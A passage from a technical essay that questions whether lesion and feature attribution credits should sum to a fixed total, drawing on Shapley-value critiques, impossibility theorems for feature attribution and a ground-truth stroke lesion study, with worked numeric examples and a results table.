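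One of their examples is a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and average zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero. The full output appears only once the last input is known, so every input gets an equal share. With inputs of 50 and 0.1, the output is 5 and each input gets 2.5. Raising the smaller input by 1 would add 50 to the output, while raising the larger one by 1 would add 0.1, and the equal credits don't reflect this difference. They are reasonable for describing what happens when an input returns to its average, because the output drops to zero whichever input it is. But the example counts against using them to decide which input to change.

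Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley credits explain why the score is v(N) rather than v(∅). With inputs, v(∅) is typically the average output, which may not be the output for any real case. With components, it is the score of the fully ablated network, and few people wonder why a working network does better than that. A neurologist who asks why a patient speaks haltingly compares the patient with a healthy speaker. Only the states between the patient's brain and an intact one are relevant to that question, and a brain with every part removed is not one of them.

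Kumar and colleagues base their objection to splitting an outcome on an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because every long-winged beetle needs it and either mutation will do. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with dividing the outcome additively among the three causes. Shapley's rule only partly supports this view. For a beetle with both mutations, it credits the temperature with 2/3 of the outcome and each mutation with 1/6, so the temperature gets the most credit, as people prefer. For a beetle with one mutation, the temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each, so the credits no longer reflect the preference.

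The same calculation applies to a network that needs both A and B. If the network gains a component C that is an exact copy of B, A's credit rises from 40 to 53.3 points, and B and C get 13.3 each. A does what it did before, and removing it still causes an 80-point drop. But the total is fixed, so A's extra credit comes out of what B had. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for duplicated inputs and point out that an analyst can change the credits by deciding whether to count the duplicate. One could argue for A's higher credit, since A is now harder to replace than B. But B and C together get only 26.7 points for the same job that B got 40 for when it was the only copy.

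*Explainability is NOT a Game*, a 2023 critique, reports that Shapley scores can be zero for a relevant input and non-zero for an irrelevant one. It attributes part of the problem to sets of inputs that the calculation should not count. This is an objection to the choice of coalitions, so an analyst who accepts it can still have credits that add up to a total, for example by starting every order from a working core.

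### Credits that cannot predict the next change

Kumar and colleagues give another example, with a single input x. The model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. Because x is the only input, the axiom requires its credit to be 2 − 0 = 2. Any change to x would lower the output, since 2 is the maximum, even though the large positive credit suggests that a higher x would raise it.

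*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of example into a general result about rules that are complete and linear. A rule is complete if the credits sum to the output minus the average output over some reference cases, which is the efficiency axiom for inputs. A rule is linear, in the paper's sense, if each input's credit depends only on that input's function when the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs.

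The core of their proof uses a model whose output depends on only one input. Linearity reduces that input's credit to the credit in a one-input model, and completeness then makes it the current output minus the average output. We can change the average by altering the model away from the current value while leaving it unchanged nearby, so we can give the credit any value. A credit of 3, for example, can therefore come from a model whose output is rising, falling or flat at the current value.

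Suppose someone uses the credit to decide whether a model responds to small changes in an input. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the two sum to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip. The theorem requires models flexible enough to behave differently in different parts of the input space, as ordinary neural networks are. It covers only the worst case, but they also show that for a simple family of random polynomials, the credit and the slope at the point of interest have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

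Bilodeau and colleagues then tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 examples per network. They checked whether credits could show which direction to move an input to raise the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. Shapley-based credits and Integrated Gradients, whose credits must also add up to a total, came close to random guessing almost everywhere. Simple gradients and local approximations, which don't have to sum to anything, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images every method was close to guessing, so dropping the sum requirement doesn't guarantee success. They attribute the failures to both the sum requirement and the reliance on distant reference cases, but the experiments don't separate the two.

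The theorem doesn't transfer directly to lesions, because a component that is either intact or removed has no nearby values. But the two networks at the start of this section give a small version of it. A rule that treats A and B alike and distributes 80 points must credit A with 40 in both networks, so someone who sees only the credits can't tell in which network removing A would hurt. If they answer yes with probability p, they detect the harmful removal with probability p and correctly identify the harmless one with probability 1 − p, and these again sum to 1. One leave-one-out experiment would show whether removing A hurts. For inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question and running the model enough times to answer it.

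Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, go further and drop the requirement that credits add up to the total. They show that complete, linear credits that give zero to unused inputs are close to slope times distance from the reference whenever the model is nearly linear. They consider these conditions too restrictive, so they keep only linearity. They start with the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside, choose credits for those directly rather than deriving them from axioms, and build other models from them. With their simplest choice for two inputs, an input's credit is the model's output averaged over all values of the other input.

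Without the discarded conditions, the rule would give each input a credit of 10 in a model that always outputs 10, even though the model ignores both inputs. Applied to lesions, the rule would credit every component with the score of the empty network. This is not a flaw in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's whole framework, which allows other choices for the simple models, but the user has to rule this one out.

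### What a total is good for

The best-known argument for a fixed total is that it singles out one rule. Without efficiency, a family of semivalues meets the other axioms. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) similarly notes that loosening efficiency or additivity permits more rules and loses Shapley's uniqueness result. A single rule is useful in practice because experimenters can't choose whichever rule favours their preferred component.

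Efficiency alone doesn't determine the rule. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a large family of rules that all satisfy it. Each uses some probability distribution over the orders in which components join, and the gains along every order telescope to the same sum. For the network that needs both components, always adding A first gives A nothing and B 80, always adding B first gives the reverse, and mixtures produce every split in between. The other axioms, in particular symmetry, fix the split at 40 and 40.

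Il Idrissi and colleagues nevertheless regard efficiency as the one axiom that explanations of models must keep, because it ties the credits to the quantity being explained. They think the other axioms do little to justify a method, because those axioms govern how the coalition scores are combined, not what the scores measure. In one of their examples, a model adds two inputs, and a third input that it never uses has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. To explain the variation in the output, Shapley's rule gives the three inputs 34%, 50% and 16%. Proportional marginal effects, another efficient rule, gives 50%, 50% and 0%. Both sets sum to 100%, so checking the total would not show that Shapley's rule credits an input the model never uses.

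Their case for the axiom is incomplete for ablated networks. They require the full system's score to equal the quantity of interest but place no requirement on the empty score, v(∅). If the score is accuracy, efficient credits therefore add up only to the difference between the full system's accuracy and v(∅). This problem doesn't arise for variance, because the explained variance is zero when no inputs are known. For a network, how well the credits account for the quantity of interest depends on how meaningful v(∅) is.

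Checking credits against a total may also reveal a component that the experimenter left off the list, if that component can substitute for a listed one. Suppose the list contains only A, and B stays intact throughout. If either component suffices, the score with A removed is still 90, so A's credit is 0. An experimenter who knows that a fully ablated network should score 10 will see 80 unexplained points and look for another component. But if the network needs both components, the check misses B, because removing A lowers the score from 90 to 10 and A gets all 80 points.

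Finally, credits with a common total are easy to compare. A component with 40 of 80 points has half the credit, whereas leave-one-out would assign the whole gain to each of A and B when the network needs both. The comparison is valid only if everyone uses the same list of components, as the duplicate of B showed. A laboratory that treats B and its copy as one component reports 40 and 40, while one that treats them separately reports 53.3, 13.3 and 13.3. Both reports total 80, so they look more comparable than they are.

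These benefits don't show that the credits are right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that for one method of crediting inputs, a mathematical proof guarantees the correct sum, whatever the data or the type of network. Any other method with such a proof gives the same guarantee, so its credits add up just as exactly for an untrained network.

### Dividing a product or playing a role

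Dubey and colleagues required credits to add up to a fixed total for dividing a payoff fairly, but not for describing a player's prospects in a role. Whether lesion credits have to add up depends on which of these they are meant to do.

Shares have to add up when they divide something limited. If two companies supply the data for a product and split the income from it, paying one more leaves less for the other, and the payments must add up to the income. Responsibility for a network's performance isn't limited in this way. If the network needs both A and B, A can be responsible for all 80 points without making B any less responsible, just as the genetic defect in phenylketonuria doesn't make the diet any less responsible. For this reason, lesion credit seems more like a description of a component's role than a share of the performance, so it doesn't have to add up.

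But a role's prospects depend on the circumstances. Let t be the probability that the other component is working. A's expected gain is then 80t when the network needs both components and 80(1 − t) when either suffices. If components rarely fail and t is 0.99, the credits are 79.2 and 0.8, which distinguishes the two networks. At t = 1/2 both credits are 40. Shapley's rule averages over all values of t, which also gives 40 for both. Someone who knows how often components fail has no reason to average over other values of t.

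Neighbouring brain regions share a blood supply, so strokes damage them together, and some combinations of lesions are common while others hardly ever occur. A credit meant to describe what a region contributes among stroke patients would weight each combination by its frequency. Shapley's weights instead depend only on how many regions are intact, and they include the state in which none are.

Some lesion studies do come close to dividing up a total. In the face-drawing network, the experimenters wanted to break a finished picture down into contributions from the network's filters. In the simulated brain, the goal was to break the influence on one region down into contributions from the others. A breakdown that left part of the picture unexplained, or explained part of it twice, would fail. Even there, the axiom guarantees only that the parts sum to the whole, and splitting credit equally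 between two filters that produce a line together is still a convention.

### Lesions with known answers

Researchers can test credit rules on systems where they have set the true answer in advance. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) did this in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*. They mapped the real lesions of 581 stroke patients onto 41 brain regions and gave each patient an invented performance score that depended on only one or two of the regions. They then checked which regions each method picked out.

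They compared four methods. Two assess each region separately, either by testing whether patients with damage there score differently or by correlating the damage with the score. The third trains a program to predict the scores from all the regions and credits each region with the rise in prediction error without it. The fourth is Shapley-value lesion analysis, which uses a trained predictor to estimate scores for combinations of lesions that no patient had.

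When only one region was responsible and scores were either 0 or 1, the Shapley and prediction-error methods classified every region correctly. The comparison of damaged and undamaged patients classified 48% correctly and the correlation 33%, mostly because they also credited regions that strokes tend to damage along with the true one. This result doesn't show how to share credit, since only one region was responsible.

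The two-region simulations include both kinds of network discussed above. The synergistic network performs normally only if both regions are intact, and the redundant network fails only if both are damaged. A third network, called mutual inhibition, fails if exactly one region is damaged and performs normally otherwise. The table lists the accuracies that Zavaglia and colleagues report, along with the exact credits that follow from these rules.

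| Interaction | Score with neither, one and both intact | Leave-one-out credit of each | Shapley credit of each | Accuracy, Shapley method | Accuracy, prediction-error method | Accuracy, comparison of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Redundant | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 93% | 98% | 47% |
| Mutual inhibition | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 47% |

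Zavaglia and colleagues counted a result as correct if the chosen regions got some credit, in any amount, and all the others got none. For the synergistic pair, credits of 1/2 and 1/2 would pass, and so would 1 and 1, or 0.9 and 0.1. Leave-one-out would fail for the redundant pair because it gives neither region any credit. Crediting each region with its gain over the empty state would fail for the synergistic pair for the same reason. The prediction-error method has no fixed total and did as well as the Shapley method in these tests, or slightly better, so the tests provide no evidence for or against the efficiency axiom.

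In the mutual-inhibition case, the score is 1 with both regions intact and 1 with both damaged, so the total to share is zero. Each region lowers the score by 1 if it joins first and raises it by 1 if it joins second, so its exact Shapley credit is also zero. An exact calculation would therefore miss both regions by the study's own standard, yet the Shapley method found 96% of them. The credits it found must have come from sampling the orders unevenly or from a predictor that got some combinations wrong. For example, if the predictor had been trained on few patients with damage to both regions and wrongly predicted failure for them, the pair would look synergistic, and this error alone would give each region a useful credit of 1/2.

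Zavaglia and colleagues also ran versions in which the score varied smoothly with the amount of damage, and there they defined redundancy as the average of how intact the two regions were. Under that definition each region contributes its own half and neither can stand in for the other, as with two men laying bricks, so every rule in this debate agrees that the credits should be 1/2 and 1/2. The Shapley method was right about only 64% of the regions, and 19% of its credit went to regions with no role. This was the only two-region case in which the right amounts were beyond dispute, but the study didn't score the amounts.
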